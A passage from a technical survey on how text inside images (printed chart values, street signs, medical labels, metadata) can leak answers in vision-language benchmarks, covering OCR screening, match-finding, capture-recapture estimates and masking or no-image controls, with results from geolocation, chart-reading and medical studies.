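Wu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ChartInsights*, found an exception. They made 356 variants of 35 charts, changing one element at a time, and tested GPT-4o on them with 17,972 prompts covering ten tasks. Removing the printed values lowered overall accuracy on all seven chart types, but raised accuracy by 17.5% on finding anomalies and by 5.5% on filtering (picking out the data points that meet a condition). Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o compared the shapes when it had no numbers to compare.

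That explanation is plausible for anomalies, since an unusually tall bar is easier to see than an unusually large number in a list. The other results don't fit it well, because larger labels also helped with anomalies and filtering, although they should have drawn more attention to the numbers. The result also comes from only 35 charts.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with the same model, GPT-4o. On their bar charts, removing the values lowered its accuracy on anomalies from 87.0% to 69.1%, and on filtering from 81.1% to 43.5%. The anomaly questions must have been very different in the two studies, because GPT-4o answered only 34.0% of them correctly in the main ChartInsights test. In Zhang and colleagues' test, InternVL2 and ChartAssistant gained 1 or 2 points on anomalies when the values were removed. These results don't show that printed text always makes a question easier, but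 there is no good evidence that removing it reliably helps on any task.

### Newer models

All the models in these three studies are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model reads a bare chart. Later work suggests that the gap has narrowed but not closed.

He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, drew 50 charts with and without printed values and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, for the underlying numbers. They measured the average percentage error,

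error = (100/*n*) Σ |*v* − *v̂*| / |*v*|,

where *v* is a true value, *v̂* is the model's answer and *n* is the number of values. They left out true values of zero and capped each individual error at 100%. The error was 1.3% with printed values and 7.2% without them when the model filled in a whole table. Asking for one value at a time gave almost the same result, 1.8% and 7.4%. In a separate test, the model produced a table with the right rows and columns for 194 of 200 charts, so it was good at reading the names and headings. Its weakness was in turning lengths and positions into numbers.

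He and colleagues then built a benchmark of 3,600 charts and removed the printed values from all of them, because people who extract data from published figures usually do so when the values aren't printed. A benchmark full of printed values would test a task that hardly anyone needs done. They kept the axes and their numbers, as someone following the procedure would also do.

This benchmark divides each error by the largest value in the chart instead of the true value. Dividing by the true value would make an answer of 0.1 for a true value of 0.001 an enormous error, even though nobody could see the difference on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 3.8% on bar charts and 28.0% on radar charts, which plot values along spokes around a centre. A small model that He and colleagues trained first on reading coordinates and then on whole charts had an error of 4.9% over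 all chart types, compared with 6.7% for Gemini. Training can therefore improve this skill, but a benchmark with printed values might not show the improvement.

*PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) tested nine models on 300 synthetic charts of six types, including bar and line charts with and without printed values. Its score, numeric F1, combines the share of the true numbers that the model finds with the share of the model's numbers that are true. A number counts as found if the model's value is within 5% of it. Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.0% overall. Since no model scored above 97.3% on box plots, Gemini must have averaged at least 89% on the bar and line charts without printed values, even if it was perfect on the other three types.

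That result is much better than GPT-4o's, but differences between the tests probably favor the newer model. Carstensen's score counts any number in the table, including years and other numbers in the row labels, which the model can copy from the axis. It also doesn't check whether a value belongs to the right bar. The charts with and without printed values show different data, so they are not matched pairs (the same item in original and edited form).

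There is also evidence that models can read a bare chart as a person would, by combining a bar's height with the scale. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) studied this in two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. It used *activation patching*, which copies some of a model's internal vectors from its run on one chart into its run on another and records how the answer changes. When two charts differed by one tick in the height of a bar, copying the vectors for the region where the height changed had more effect than copying those for the unchanged part of the bar. Copying the bar's height from one chart and the scale from another led both models to favour the value that the combination implied. Models can therefore estimate values from a chart to some degree, and removing the printed values is a fair way to test that skill.

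### Keeping both types of chart

A benchmark can include charts both with and without printed values, but it should mark them differently. If a chart prints the value 1,250, an answer of 1,350 is plainly wrong. But if the model has to estimate that value from an axis that runs to 10,000, 1,350 is about as good an answer as a careful person could give. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for turning document pages into text and data, allows small differences when the model has to estimate a value from an axis.

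Their results also include recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the best general model overall, which scored 94.1 out of 100 on tables and 74.1 on charts. The gap is only a rough sign that charts are still harder than printed numbers, because the chart score combines both types of chart and penalizes serious errors heavily. Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, whose own product came first, so their marking rule is more useful here than their ranking.

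A more lenient margin makes the marking fair, but a single average still depends on how many charts of each type the benchmark contains. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o scores 85.0% on bar charts with printed values and 53.4% on those without. It would therefore average 78.7% on a benchmark where 80% of the bar charts had printed values (0.8 × 85.0 + 0.2 × 53.4), but 59.7% on one where only 20% did. The averages differ by 19 points even though the model's ability to estimate a value from a bar is the same. Reporting the two scores separately, with the number of charts behind each, avoids this problem and lets readers use the one that matches their charts.

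## Screening a benchmark for answer-revealing text

After deciding which text counts as a leak, an evaluator has to find it, often among thousands of images. A practical order is to run OCR on every image, clean and translate the transcripts, compare them with the answer and the options, have a model judge what remains, and have people review the items it flags. Each step works only on the previous step's output, so reviewers may never see a sign that OCR misses.

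### Reading every image

OCR should run on the original files, even if the model will receive smaller copies. Swastik R (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, did this for 980 science and mathematics questions with images. The software found English words in 43.2% of the images, mostly short labels such as axis titles and legends. Another 15.4% had only numbers, units, symbols or similar text. A manual check of 40 images agreed with the software on whether English words were present in 39 of them. OCR still found English words in 422 of the 423 images that had them after they were shrunk to at most 512 pixels, so sending a model smaller images does not protect against leaks.

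But finding at least one word in an image is easier than finding all of them, and street photographs are harder to read than printed labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used OCR in *SIGNPOST-Bench* to find street and travel photographs with signs whose words they could change. They used only the English recogniser for three of their four image collections. For the fourth, a set of Chinese street views, they added a Chinese recogniser and dropped detections with confidence below 0.3. They also discarded single characters, strings of digits, web addresses and known watermarks.

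Those settings are reasonable for choosing signs to edit, but they would work poorly for finding leaks. An English recogniser can miss a Thai shop sign, and the later filters would throw out a postcode or a web address ending in a country code. To find leaks, an evaluator should run a recogniser for every script likely to appear, keep short and uncertain strings, and accept more false alarms.

Small and rotated text needs extra OCR passes. One method is to cut each image into overlapping tiles, enlarge them, and run OCR on each tile at several angles. *VistaHop* (2026) used a similar approach to build a benchmark of visual search questions. A segmentation model outlined the objects in each picture, then Gemini 3.1 Pro read the text in each cropped region and identified what the region showed.

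OCR software also struggles with ornate or partly hidden lettering. A vision-language model can sometimes read it, so it helps to have one transcribe the images too. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini in their medical audit, giving it only the images and telling it to copy the visible text without judging whether that text revealed an answer. A model that hasn't been given the question is less likely to transcribe a plausible answer that isn't in the image. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) also used blind readings, along with model-assisted screening and visual review, to exclude unclear text and leaked answers from its benchmark of 781 images, which tests how well models read words in scenes.

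### Cleaning and matching the transcripts

Raw transcripts are messy. *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* mentions duplicated fragments, broken symbols and text in a different order from the figure. Cleaning them means converting text to lower case, standardising accents and punctuation, joining words split across lines, and expanding abbreviations. The original string should stay alongside the cleaned one, because cleaning can remove a clue, such as an accent that occurs in only one language.

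The text and the answers also have to be in the same language. Swastik R translated the questions and options into six Indian languages but left the images in English. A program that compared the Hindi options with an English label would find no match even if the label named the answer. Translating the label can itself cause misses, for example by turning a restaurant's name into an ordinary word, so an evaluator should also spell foreign names in the alphabet of the answers.

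The program can then look for four types of match.

| Type of match | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Shoreline" on a sign and in the answer | Misread letters and other spellings |
| Fuzzy | "Shorelime" in the transcript for "Shoreline" | Different words for the same thing |
| Synonym | "Heart attack" for "myocardial infarction" | Terms missing from the list of synonyms |
| Indirect clue | "Northgate Way" for Seattle | Facts that the person or model searching doesn't know |

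Fuzzy matching usually counts the letters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. If that number is *d* and the longer word has *L* letters, then

similarity = 1 − *d*/*L*.

"Shorelime" differs from "Shoreline" by one letter in nine, so their similarity is 0.89. A threshold of 0.8 would match them despite the error, but it would also match "ileum", part of the small intestine, with "ilium", part of the hip bone. Short words therefore need a stricter threshold than long ones.

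The program should compare the text with every option, because a label that names the correct answer is much less of a clue if the image also names the wrong options. Many matches are harmless for other reasons. In 29.7% of Swastik R's items, a content word from the question or options also appeared in the image, but an axis title that repeats a word from the question doesn't reveal the answer. Across 7,706 medical items, Wang and colleagues found 233 complete and 608 partial matches between options and text in the images, but rated only 60 items as high-risk, so at least 173 of the complete matches were not high-risk.

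Indirect clues are the hardest to find, and they are very common in street photographs. Li, Liu and colleagues used automatic rules to sort 5,111 photographs by their most revealing text. The text identified a specific place, such as a street or business, in 18% of the photographs. In 75%, it only narrowed the location to a language or cultural region, and in 7% it gave little indication of the location. Two people who labelled 350 of the photographs agreed on 83.4%, so the boundaries between categories are somewhat unclear.

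Text from the middle group can be enough to identify the country, but it usually leaves many possibilities for the city. Text can matter even less when all the photographs come from one country. In IMAGEO-Bench, Li and colleagues found that the text in such a set was often just chain names and common business labels.

An evaluator can find indirect clues by giving a model each string without the image, asking what the string suggests, and comparing the reply with the correct answer. The model should not see the answer first, or it may invent a connection to it.

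### Judging and reviewing the matches

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the matches in their audit, giving it the images, the question, the options and the correct answer. Their instructions distinguished unnecessary text that names or strongly suggests the answer from text that the task needs. The instructions also included separate categories for images that show several options about equally and for text that couldn't be removed without ruining the item.

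A judge can miss a clue because it can't interpret the text. If the model under test can interpret it, the leak goes unnoticed, so the judge should be at least as capable as the strongest model in the evaluation. Using two judges from different developers also helps.

*ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this kind of screening for a different fault, questions about several images that a model could answer from just one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each answered every item without the images, then with them, and gave a verdict on the item. A person settled the disagreements. Two reviewers later checked a sample of 1,000 items and agreed with the verdicts in 82.6% of their answers. They agreed with each other on 82.3% of the items, so the procedure matched a reviewer about as often as a second reviewer did. People may agree more or less often about text leaks, but evaluators should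 expect some disputed cases and have at least two people check each flagged item.

Reviewers need the image, the transcript and the definition of the target skill. They also need to know the subject and be able to read the script. A reviewer who can't read Georgian is no better than the software at noticing that a Georgian sign names the town. Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged items to find misses, since reviewing flagged items can only correct false alarms.

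### Where the text hides

Wang and colleagues catalogue possible clues in medical exam questions. The table lists the locations of revealing text from their catalogue, along with similar cases from other kinds of benchmark.

| Place | What it can reveal in a medical item | A similar case elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic label | The disease or procedure | A species name under a photograph of a bird |
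| Anatomy label | The structure that the question asks about | A part's name in a diagram of a machine |
| Panel title, legend or caption | The diagnosis, the target structure or the type of scan | A chart title that states the trend |
| Scanner overlay | The side of the body, the scan protocol or a measurement | A place and date printed on a frame by a dashboard camera |
| Watermark or page design | The source, which may suggest a group of diseases | The logo of a local tourist office |
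| Screenshot | Report text, a menu or a highlighted answer | A map with the street name in the search box |
| Brand name on a device | The type of implant or treatment | A regional petrol company's sign |
| File name, alternative text or other metadata | The diagnosis or the part of the body | The coordinates of a photograph |

Overlays and watermarks are often in corners and margins, so the screen has to cover the whole image, not just the medically relevant part. It also has to cover every image in an item. One of Wang and colleagues' items asks for the diagnosis of a 77-year-old man with heart trouble, and the correct answer is "dystrophic calcification". One of the item's images contains a comparison table with those exact words.

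Another item shows an abdominal X-ray and asks about a foreign object. The object is a filter in the inferior vena cava, the large vein that carries blood from the lower body to the heart. The word "OPTEASE", a brand of such filters, is legible in the image. The correct option doesn't contain this word, so only someone who knows the brand would recognise the clue. The model that answered correctly cited the filter's shape and position, which are legitimate evidence, so it isn't clear whether the brand name made any difference.

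### Clues outside the picture

OCR detects only text visible in the image, so it misses answers that reach the model in other ways. Digital cameras store EXIF data in the image file, such as the date, the camera model and often the GPS coordinates. A chat system that can run code on an uploaded file can read this data, though a model that receives only pixels can't. File names and alternative text (the description attached to an image on a web page) can also reveal the answer if the evaluation program sends them with the image.

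In April 2025, Sam Patterson, a Master-level GeoGuessr player, played five rounds against OpenAI's o3. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, the model got all five countries right and twice came within a few hundred metres of the location. Patterson also put false GPS coordinates in the image files. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports that when Patterson reminded o3 to read the data with Python, it found that the coordinates pointed to suburban Bangkok but rejected them because the photograph showed a landscape from the coffee-growing Andes.

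The test shows that o3 could read a location from a file, but it is weak evidence that such data is harmless. A location on the wrong continent is easy to reject, whereas true coordinates would have matched the scene, leaving no reason to ignore them. A more informative test would have used false coordinates 100 kilometres away in similar countryside.

A chat system may also use details from the user's earlier conversations. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, had to turn off ChatGPT's memory to prevent this. When a different user's photographs gave strikingly good results, commenters quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* suspected hidden metadata, memory or the user's internet address.

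An evaluator can rule out most of these routes without knowing whether a model would use them. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), a study of geolocation in South Korea, removed the metadata from photographs before testing commercial models on them. It takes little effort to save only the pixels to a new file, give the file a random name and start a session without memory. A log of exactly what the program sent to the model lets others check that these steps worked.

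### The MedQA-MM audit

Wang and colleagues' audit shows how few items can remain after each stage. It covered six sets of medical multiple-choice questions with images: MedXpertQA-MM (2,000 items), the health and medicine part of MMMU (1,712), JAMA Clinical Challenge (1,621), NEJM Image Challenge (1,007), MedThinkVQA (720) and image questions from the study platform AMBOSS (646). These 7,706 items contained 13,940 images, and a first screen found text in 5,645 of them (40%).

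A separate audit then looked for text that revealed the answer. It counted only text in the pixels, not the question, metadata, file names or captions outside the image. The table counts items, which can each have several images.

| Stage | Items |
|---|---|
| At least some text in the images | 4,122 |
| Text overlaps partly or completely with the correct answer | 172 |
| Text reveals or strongly suggests the answer (high-risk) | 65 |
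| An edit could remove the leak without invalidating the item | 15 |
| The edited item passed automatic checks | 14 |

The 65 high-risk items are 1.6% of the items with text and 0.8% of the 7,706 items in the main audit. Dividing 65 by the number of images would mix items with images and make leaks look even rarer. The comparison with the options, which found 60 high-risk items, is a different analysis, and Wang and colleagues warn against treating the two counts as interchangeable.

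Only 15 of the 65 items were directly repairable, because many of the images contained labels that the task needed or text that was impossible to remove without damaging the item. Models checked whether each edit had removed the leak without creating a new shortcut, altering the medical content or making the question unanswerable. Because models did the checking, a person still needs to confirm that the images in the 14 items that passed are medically sound.

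The count of 65 also depends on GPT-5.4's judgement. Medical experts reviewed samples of Wang and colleagues' other edits, but none of the items with revealing text. The true number could be lower if GPT-5.4 flagged text that doesn't reveal the answer. It could also be higher, because GPT-5.4 assessed only text that overlapped with the correct answer, and an indirect clue such as a brand name may not overlap.

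The low rate probably doesn't apply outside medical imaging. A diagnosis seldom appears on a scan unless someone adds it, but towns and shops have signs with their names on them, which can appear in photos.

### From a suspected clue to a proven effect

A clue in an image doesn't affect the score if the model ignores or misuses it. In one of Wang and colleagues' items, a 14-year-old girl has abdominal pain, and the correct answer is a twisted left fallopian tube. A label in the image reads "Left fallopian tube". One model mentioned the label in its explanation but still chose a wrong option, in which the ovary is twisted too.

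Wang and colleagues therefore use a ladder of evidence with four levels:

1. *Screened candidate*: a rule or a model has flagged a possible clue.
2. *Ablation-supported candidate*: a model can still answer the item after losing part of it, such as the image or the question.
3. *Repair-supported candidate*: the model's behaviour changes when an edit removes or neutralises the clue and leaves the rest of the item alone.
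4. *Expert-validated candidate*: specialists agree that the edited item is medically valid and that the edit weakened the shortcut.

At the second-to-last level, experts can confirm that an edit was sound. The last level uses the models' answers to check whether the clue mattered, which expert review can't establish.

Removing an image to test for a text leak also removes the image's visual content. In the calcification item, a model answered correctly and cited the table, then answered wrongly when it received no images. The text may have revealed the answer, but the model had also lost the medical pictures it was supposed to use. A better test gives the model the question and the transcript without the image. If it answers correctly with the transcript but not with the question alone, the text is enough to reveal the answer. The model may still not rely on the text when it also has the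 image, and only editing the image can test that.

The 65 high-risk items are still on the first level as a group, because Wang and colleagues have no complete comparison of models' answers before and after removing the text. When they removed arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's fell by 3.75. An evaluator therefore can't determine how inflated a particular model's score is from the number of flagged items.

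It helps to record each item's level of evidence and the reason for keeping any text that belongs to the task. Wang and colleagues recommend marking an item as a remaining risk if reviewers can't decide.

### Estimating how many leaks the screens missed

Two independent screens of the same benchmark give a rough estimate of how many leaks both missed. Suppose one screen uses OCR and text matching, while in the other a person reads the images without seeing the first screen's results. After review, the first has found 50 real leaks and the second 40, with 32 in both lists. Together they have found 50 + 40 − 32 = 58 different leaks.

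The first screen caught 32 of the second screen's 40 leaks, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all the leaks in the benchmark, its 50 leaks imply a total of 50/0.8 = 62.5. In general, if the screens find *n*₁ and *n*₂ leaks and have *m* in common, then

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 50 × 40 / 32 = 62.5.

The benchmark would therefore have about 62 leaks, including about four that both screens missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them and counting the marked ones in a second catch. The estimate is also subject to chance because the numbers are small, and a standard 95% interval runs from 58, the number already found, to about 68.

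The estimate assumes that the screens are independent, meaning that a leak caught by one screen is as likely as any other leak to be caught by the second. Both screens will probably find large, clear signs and miss tiny or faded ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the benchmark also had 20 leaks in a script that neither screen could read, the true total would be about 82, but the estimate would still be about 62.

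The estimate is instead too high if the screens specialise, for example if one is good at small print and the other at handwriting, because they then find few of the same leaks. False alarms can also make it too high. If 10 of the first screen's 50 reported leaks were false alarms that the second screen hadn't flagged, the correct estimate would be 40 × 40 / 32 = 50. Reviewers should therefore check both lists before anyone does the calculation.

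The assumption is more plausible when the two methods are very different. Two vision-language models are a weaker choice, even if they come from different developers, because they may have been trained on similar data and may fail on the same images.

The random sample of unflagged items provides a check that doesn't depend on this assumption. If reviewers find no leaks in *n* randomly chosen items, we can be about 95% confident that the share of leaks among unflagged items is below 3/*n*. A sample of 300 items with no leaks therefore puts the limit at about 1%, which still allows up to about 50 leaks among 5,000 unflagged items. This limit holds only if the reviewers can recognise a leak.

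## Removing the text and measuring the change

A model may ignore a text leak, misread it, or reach the same answer from the rest of the picture. To measure how much the text adds to a score, an evaluator has to run the same items again with the text removed. The two versions of each item have the same question and correct answer, and only the image differs.

### Five runs

A single comparison isn't enough, because accuracy can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with reading. Five runs on the same items separate the main causes:

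- *Original*: the question and the unedited image.
- *Text masked*: the question and the image with all readable writing covered.
- *Non-text masked*: the question and the image with an equal area covered elsewhere.
- *No-image control*: the question alone.
- *OCR-only control*: the question and a transcript of the in-image text, without the image.

| Comparison | What it measures | What it cannot show |
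|---|---|---|
| Original and text masked | The total effect of covering the text | Whether the words or the damage to the picture caused the fall |
| Non-text masked and text masked | The effect of the words, allowing for damage | Whether the two covered areas held equally useful visual evidence |
| No-image control and random guessing | What the question and options give away | Anything about the image |
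| Original and no-image control | The contribution of the whole picture | How much of it came from writing |
| OCR-only and no-image controls | Whether the words are enough to answer | Whether the model relies on them when it has the picture |

Suppose a model scores 70% on the original images, 50% with the text masked and 66% with an equal area masked elsewhere. Masking the text lowers the score by 20 points and masking other areas lowers it by 4, so the words account for about 16 points. If the text leaks the answer, those 16 points are the best estimate of how much it inflates the score.

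Suppose the same model scores 20% without images and 48% with only the transcript. The words alone then raise its score by 28 points, well above the 16 it lost when the evaluator covered them. On some items the model can get the answer from either the words or the scene, so it can still answer correctly when the words are covered. A small drop after masking is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the text.

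The prompt and settings should stay the same in every run. The original should also be run twice, because most models give somewhat different answers each time. Wang and colleagues got such a check by accident when they edited the answer options of 306 medical items and 21 came out identical to the originals. On those 21, the models' accuracy differed by only 0.27 percentage points between the two versions, so a change of that size on edited items would not be evidence that the edit had an effect.

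### What the question gives away

The no-image control should come first because it is easy to run and can rule out in-image text as the main cause of a high score. Wang and colleagues ran it on all 7,706 items in their medical audit, along with two other runs that withheld part of the input. The table shows the average accuracy of 13 configurations of open models, where a configuration is one model run with or without extended reasoning.

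| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63 |
| Question and options | 53.96 |
| Image and options | 43.84 |
| Options only | 29.71 |
| Random guessing | about 22 |

Without images, the models kept 86% of their accuracy, falling less than 9 points on average from 62.63%. More than half of these items have writing in their images, and removing the images removed that writing too, so in-image text can't explain most of the score. It may still decide individual items, since gains on some can cancel losses on others in the average.

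How much a picture improves accuracy also depends on what other information the model has. Adding the picture raised accuracy by 14.1 points when the model had only the options, and by 8.7 points when it also had the question. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, shows the same pattern as the open models, scoring 73.3% on the full items and 61.6% without images.

The wording of the options helps explain why the models beat random guessing even without the question. In the 306 items that Wang and colleagues edited, the correct option was originally longer than the others. When they lengthened one or two of the wrong options, accuracy on the full items fell by 6.6 points. An evaluator correcting this benchmark's inflated scores would therefore need to edit the options rather than the images.

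Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that came first on a chest X-ray benchmark without seeing an X-ray. That result is from Asadi and colleagues, who also found that models describe pictures they never received. To filter items, Yuan and colleagues had five models each answer every item eight times without the image. They removed an item if the average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions. These thresholds are lenient, so a benchmark that has passed such a filter still needs its own no-image run. For example, a four-option item that the models get right 45% of the time without the image stays in, although random guessing would give 25%.

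Fu and colleagues tested eight open models on nine benchmarks, with and without the images, and found that the change in accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, average accuracy was 46.5% with images and 42.7% without. On CountBench, which asks how many objects a photograph shows, it fell from 78.6% to 9.5%. They also tried replacing the picture with a blank white image and with random noise. These are useful extra controls for a model that refuses to answer when a picture is missing.

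The questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) are at the other extreme. They accompany 540 images collected from 21 existing benchmarks. Six open models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the images and 5–9% without them, so the models clearly weren't getting most of their answers from the wording of the questions. But 72 of the images come from tests of reading and 120 are charts or other graphics, so much of the improvement may come from text in the images. The no-image control can't measure how much, so once it has ruled out the question as the source of the answers, the next step is to mask the text.

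### What a mask changes besides the words

A box over a shop sign also hides the sign's colour and part of the building behind it. The effect of losing these details can be estimated from the run with other areas masked. Lin and colleagues used such a control when they painted out text in web images.

The control works only if the covered areas are comparable. Signs tend to hang on buildings, while a randomly placed box often lands on sky or road, where it hides little useful information. Each control box should therefore have the same size and shape as the box over the text and cover a similar kind of object, but no other writing or anything the question asks about. Averaging over several placements reduces the effect of an unlucky one. This control is impossible for some images, such as an infographic with no text-free area large enough for the box.

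A mask can also reveal that text has been hidden. A black rectangle on a motorway gantry still looks like a sign, and its length can indicate the length of the name. The model may guess the missing words or refuse a question it would otherwise have attempted. Blurring keeps the sign's colour and shape visible, but light blurring can leave large letters legible. Filling the area with a generated background leaves less trace of the edit, but the generator may add a new clue, such as a style of brickwork from another country.

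Wang and colleagues removed arrows, circles and similar marks from medical images. They edited only a small crop around each mark and pasted it back, so the rest of the image stayed the same. A model compared up to five attempts and rejected any with visible remnants, new artefacts or altered medical content. They kept 200 of the 370 cases they tried, and medical experts judged 45 of a sample of 46 edits valid. The same method could remove text, but it favours images whose text can be removed cleanly. Images with a label across the organ in question would probably be excluded, so the measured effect might not hold for them.

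Incomplete masking causes the opposite error. If the evaluator covers a large sign but misses the same name on a van, the model can still read the answer, and the text will seem less important than it is. Running OCR on the masked images and asking a vision-language model to transcribe any remaining text will catch many of these cases.

As with printed values on charts, a drop in score after masking the text means the original score was inflated only if the text leaked the answer and was not part of the task.

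### Street signs in IMAGEO-Bench

Li and colleagues located signs, shop names and number plates in their photographs and measured how well OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did with and without this text. One set of photographs shows streets around the world, and the other, uploaded by Google Maps users, shows places in the United States such as restaurants, hotels and parks.

| Photographs | Model | City accuracy with text | City accuracy without | Median error with text | Median error without |
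|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World streets | o3 | 46.6% | 24.0% | 3.7 km | 186.9 km |
| World streets | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8% | 21.0% | 2.6 km | 110.6 km |
| US places | o3 | 26.1% | 18.9% | 192.3 km | 248.7 km |
| US places | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.9% | 21.4% | 146.3 km | 167.1 km |

Text mattered in both sets of photographs. On the street photographs, o3 lost 22.6 points and Gemini 27.8, about half of their correct answers. On the US photographs, they lost only 6 to 7 points, but this was still about a quarter of their correct answers because they had fewer to begin with.

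Removing the text raised the median error on the street photographs from less than 4 kilometres to more than 100. The median is the error of the middle answer. Half of the answers were within a few kilometres of the right place when the text was visible, but far fewer than half were that close once it was removed, so the middle answer became one that had missed the city altogether. A median can therefore jump even when many individual answers don't change.

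Removing the text also reversed the order of the two models on city accuracy for the street photographs. Gemini was 2.2 points ahead with the text and 3.0 points behind without it. But its median error was smaller both times, so which model is better without the text depends on the measure. The reversal could also be due to chance if there were too few photographs. If we treat the two models' results as independent samples, it would take about 1,500 photographs for the 3.0-point lead to be statistically significant at these accuracies, and about 4,000 for the 2.2-point lead. Fewer are needed if both models tend to succeed on the same photographs.

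Li and colleagues don't say how many photographs they used in this test or how they covered the text, and they report no control with other areas masked. They call the test a masking ablation, which suggests that each model received the same photographs twice, once with the text visible and once with it masked. But they also describe it as a comparison of images "with and without these cues", which could mean two different groups of photographs.

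The published accuracies could come from masking text or from comparing photographs with and without it. o3 scored 42.0% over all 6,152 street photographs, which is what it would score if 80% of them had text and it got 46.6% of those right and 24.0% of the rest. The same calculation for Gemini gives 83%. But the overall score would also be below 46.6% if the researchers had masked only photographs with text, because the full set includes harder scenes without any. The difference matters because photographs that never had text are more likely to show countryside, which is hard to locate for other reasons. The results are good evidence that models do much better on street photographs with legible text, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

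Before the benchmark began, the researchers removed 26 of the 6,178 street photographs because they had no signs or clear visual clues. Removing them could have made text seem more important, but so few were removed that any such bias is small.

Some photographs without legible text suggest that the remaining accuracy comes at least partly from recognisable landmarks. Gemini identified the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan at night from its towers and trusses, and o3 recognised Philadelphia City Hall. But o3 mistook a wooded path in Echternach, Luxembourg, for one in Cochem, Germany, about 70 kilometres away, because the trees and stucco house looked like those of the Moselle valley.

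### Redacting 120 Korean photographs

A smaller test in *AI Knows Where You Are* has a clearer design. The researchers selected 120 photographs of commercial and recreational areas from KoreaGEO, their benchmark of 1,080 South Korean street views. They covered the key text by hand and gave seven models both versions. The table shows the percentage of answers within each distance of the correct location, before and after covering the text.

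| Model | Within 1 km | Within 20 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.7 → 15.8 | 42.5 → 40.8 | 67.5 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.3 → 17.5 | 49.2 → 44.2 | 77.5 → 72.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.3 → 10.8 | 37.5 → 32.5 | 68.3 → 54.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13.3 → 9.2 | 43.3 → 35.8 | 67.5 → 60.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.3 → 4.2 | 40.0 → 30.8 | 68.3 → 45.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.3 → 3.3 | 38.3 → 23.3 | 70.8 → 49.2 |
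| GPT-4.1 nano | 4.2 → 2.5 | 35.0 → 21.7 | 69.2 → 42.5 |
| Average | 11.8 → 9.0 | 40.8 → 32.7 | 69.9 → 55.7 |

The researchers conclude that text matters most for precise locations, but their numbers don't clearly support this. On average, the models lost between a fifth and a quarter of their correct answers at each of these three distances. The researchers also tested at 100 metres, where correct answers fell by two-thirds, but only from nine to three across all seven models.

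The text hid differences between the models. In accuracy within 100 kilometres, the best and worst models were 10 points apart on the original photographs and 30 points apart on the redacted ones. The three small GPT models scored about as well as GPT-4o on the originals, but redaction lowered their scores by more than 20 points each and GPT-4o's by 7.5.

On KoreaGEO, o3 lost less than 2 points at every distance, a striking difference from its result on IMAGEO-Bench. One likely reason is that the KoreaGEO prompt includes the country, South Korea, so a sign can't help the model find it. The researchers also covered only the text they considered important, and guessing within 20 kilometres is a different measure from naming the right city. An evaluator therefore can't subtract the fall measured on one benchmark from the same model's score on another.

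The test didn't include photographs with other areas covered, so some of the loss may come from damage to the image rather than from removing the text. The test also used only one of the benchmark's nine types of place, which the researchers chose for its high privacy risk.

The same paper shows why it is better to compare each photograph with its own redacted copy than to compare different photographs. Across ten models, accuracy within 20 kilometres was 35.2% on photographs with text and 27.9% on those without. This gap of about 7 points is close to the average fall of 8 points in the redaction test, but that may be a coincidence. Accuracy was 37.4% in urban scenes and 13.6% in rural ones, and towns have more signs, so part of the 7-point gap is probably due to other differences between urban and rural scenes.

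The accuracy that remains after redaction may not reflect visual skill either, since the models may have seen Street View images in training. To check this, the researchers took 270 new photographs in Seoul. Gemini located 28.5% of Street View images and 23.7% of the new photographs to within 1 kilometre, but o3 did better on the new photographs, with 28.1% against 23.3%. Because the new photographs showed different scenes, often with clearer text, the comparison can't establish whether earlier exposure to Street View images raised the models' accuracy.

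SIGNPOST-Bench also has a version of the masking test, a text-removed condition that accompanies its altered signs.

### Giving the model only the transcript

Masking tests whether a model needs the text to answer. The OCR-only control tests whether the text is enough by giving the model only a transcript, which should contain the words exactly as the software read them and no description of the scene.

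A low score in this run doesn't rule out the text as a source of error. The transcript of a bar chart lists the printed values but may not show which bar each one belongs to, so a model could fail with the transcript and still copy the right number from the image. A high score can also mislead, because some models reason better from typed text, as Qwen3-VL-8B did on maths problems in Sun and colleagues' comparison.

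The closest published control to this one uses captions. Fu and colleagues had one model, InternVL3-14B, describe each image, then gave the descriptions to eight models in place of the pictures. They compared the two scores with a measure that they call caption substitution:

caption substitution = (accuracy with image − accuracy with caption) / accuracy with image.

A caption substitution of zero means the model scores as well with the caption as with the image, and a negative value means it scores better with the caption. In about a third of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did at least as well with the caption. On MMMU, InternVL3.5-14B scored 48.6% with images and had a caption substitution of −19.2%, which implies a score of about 58% with captions.

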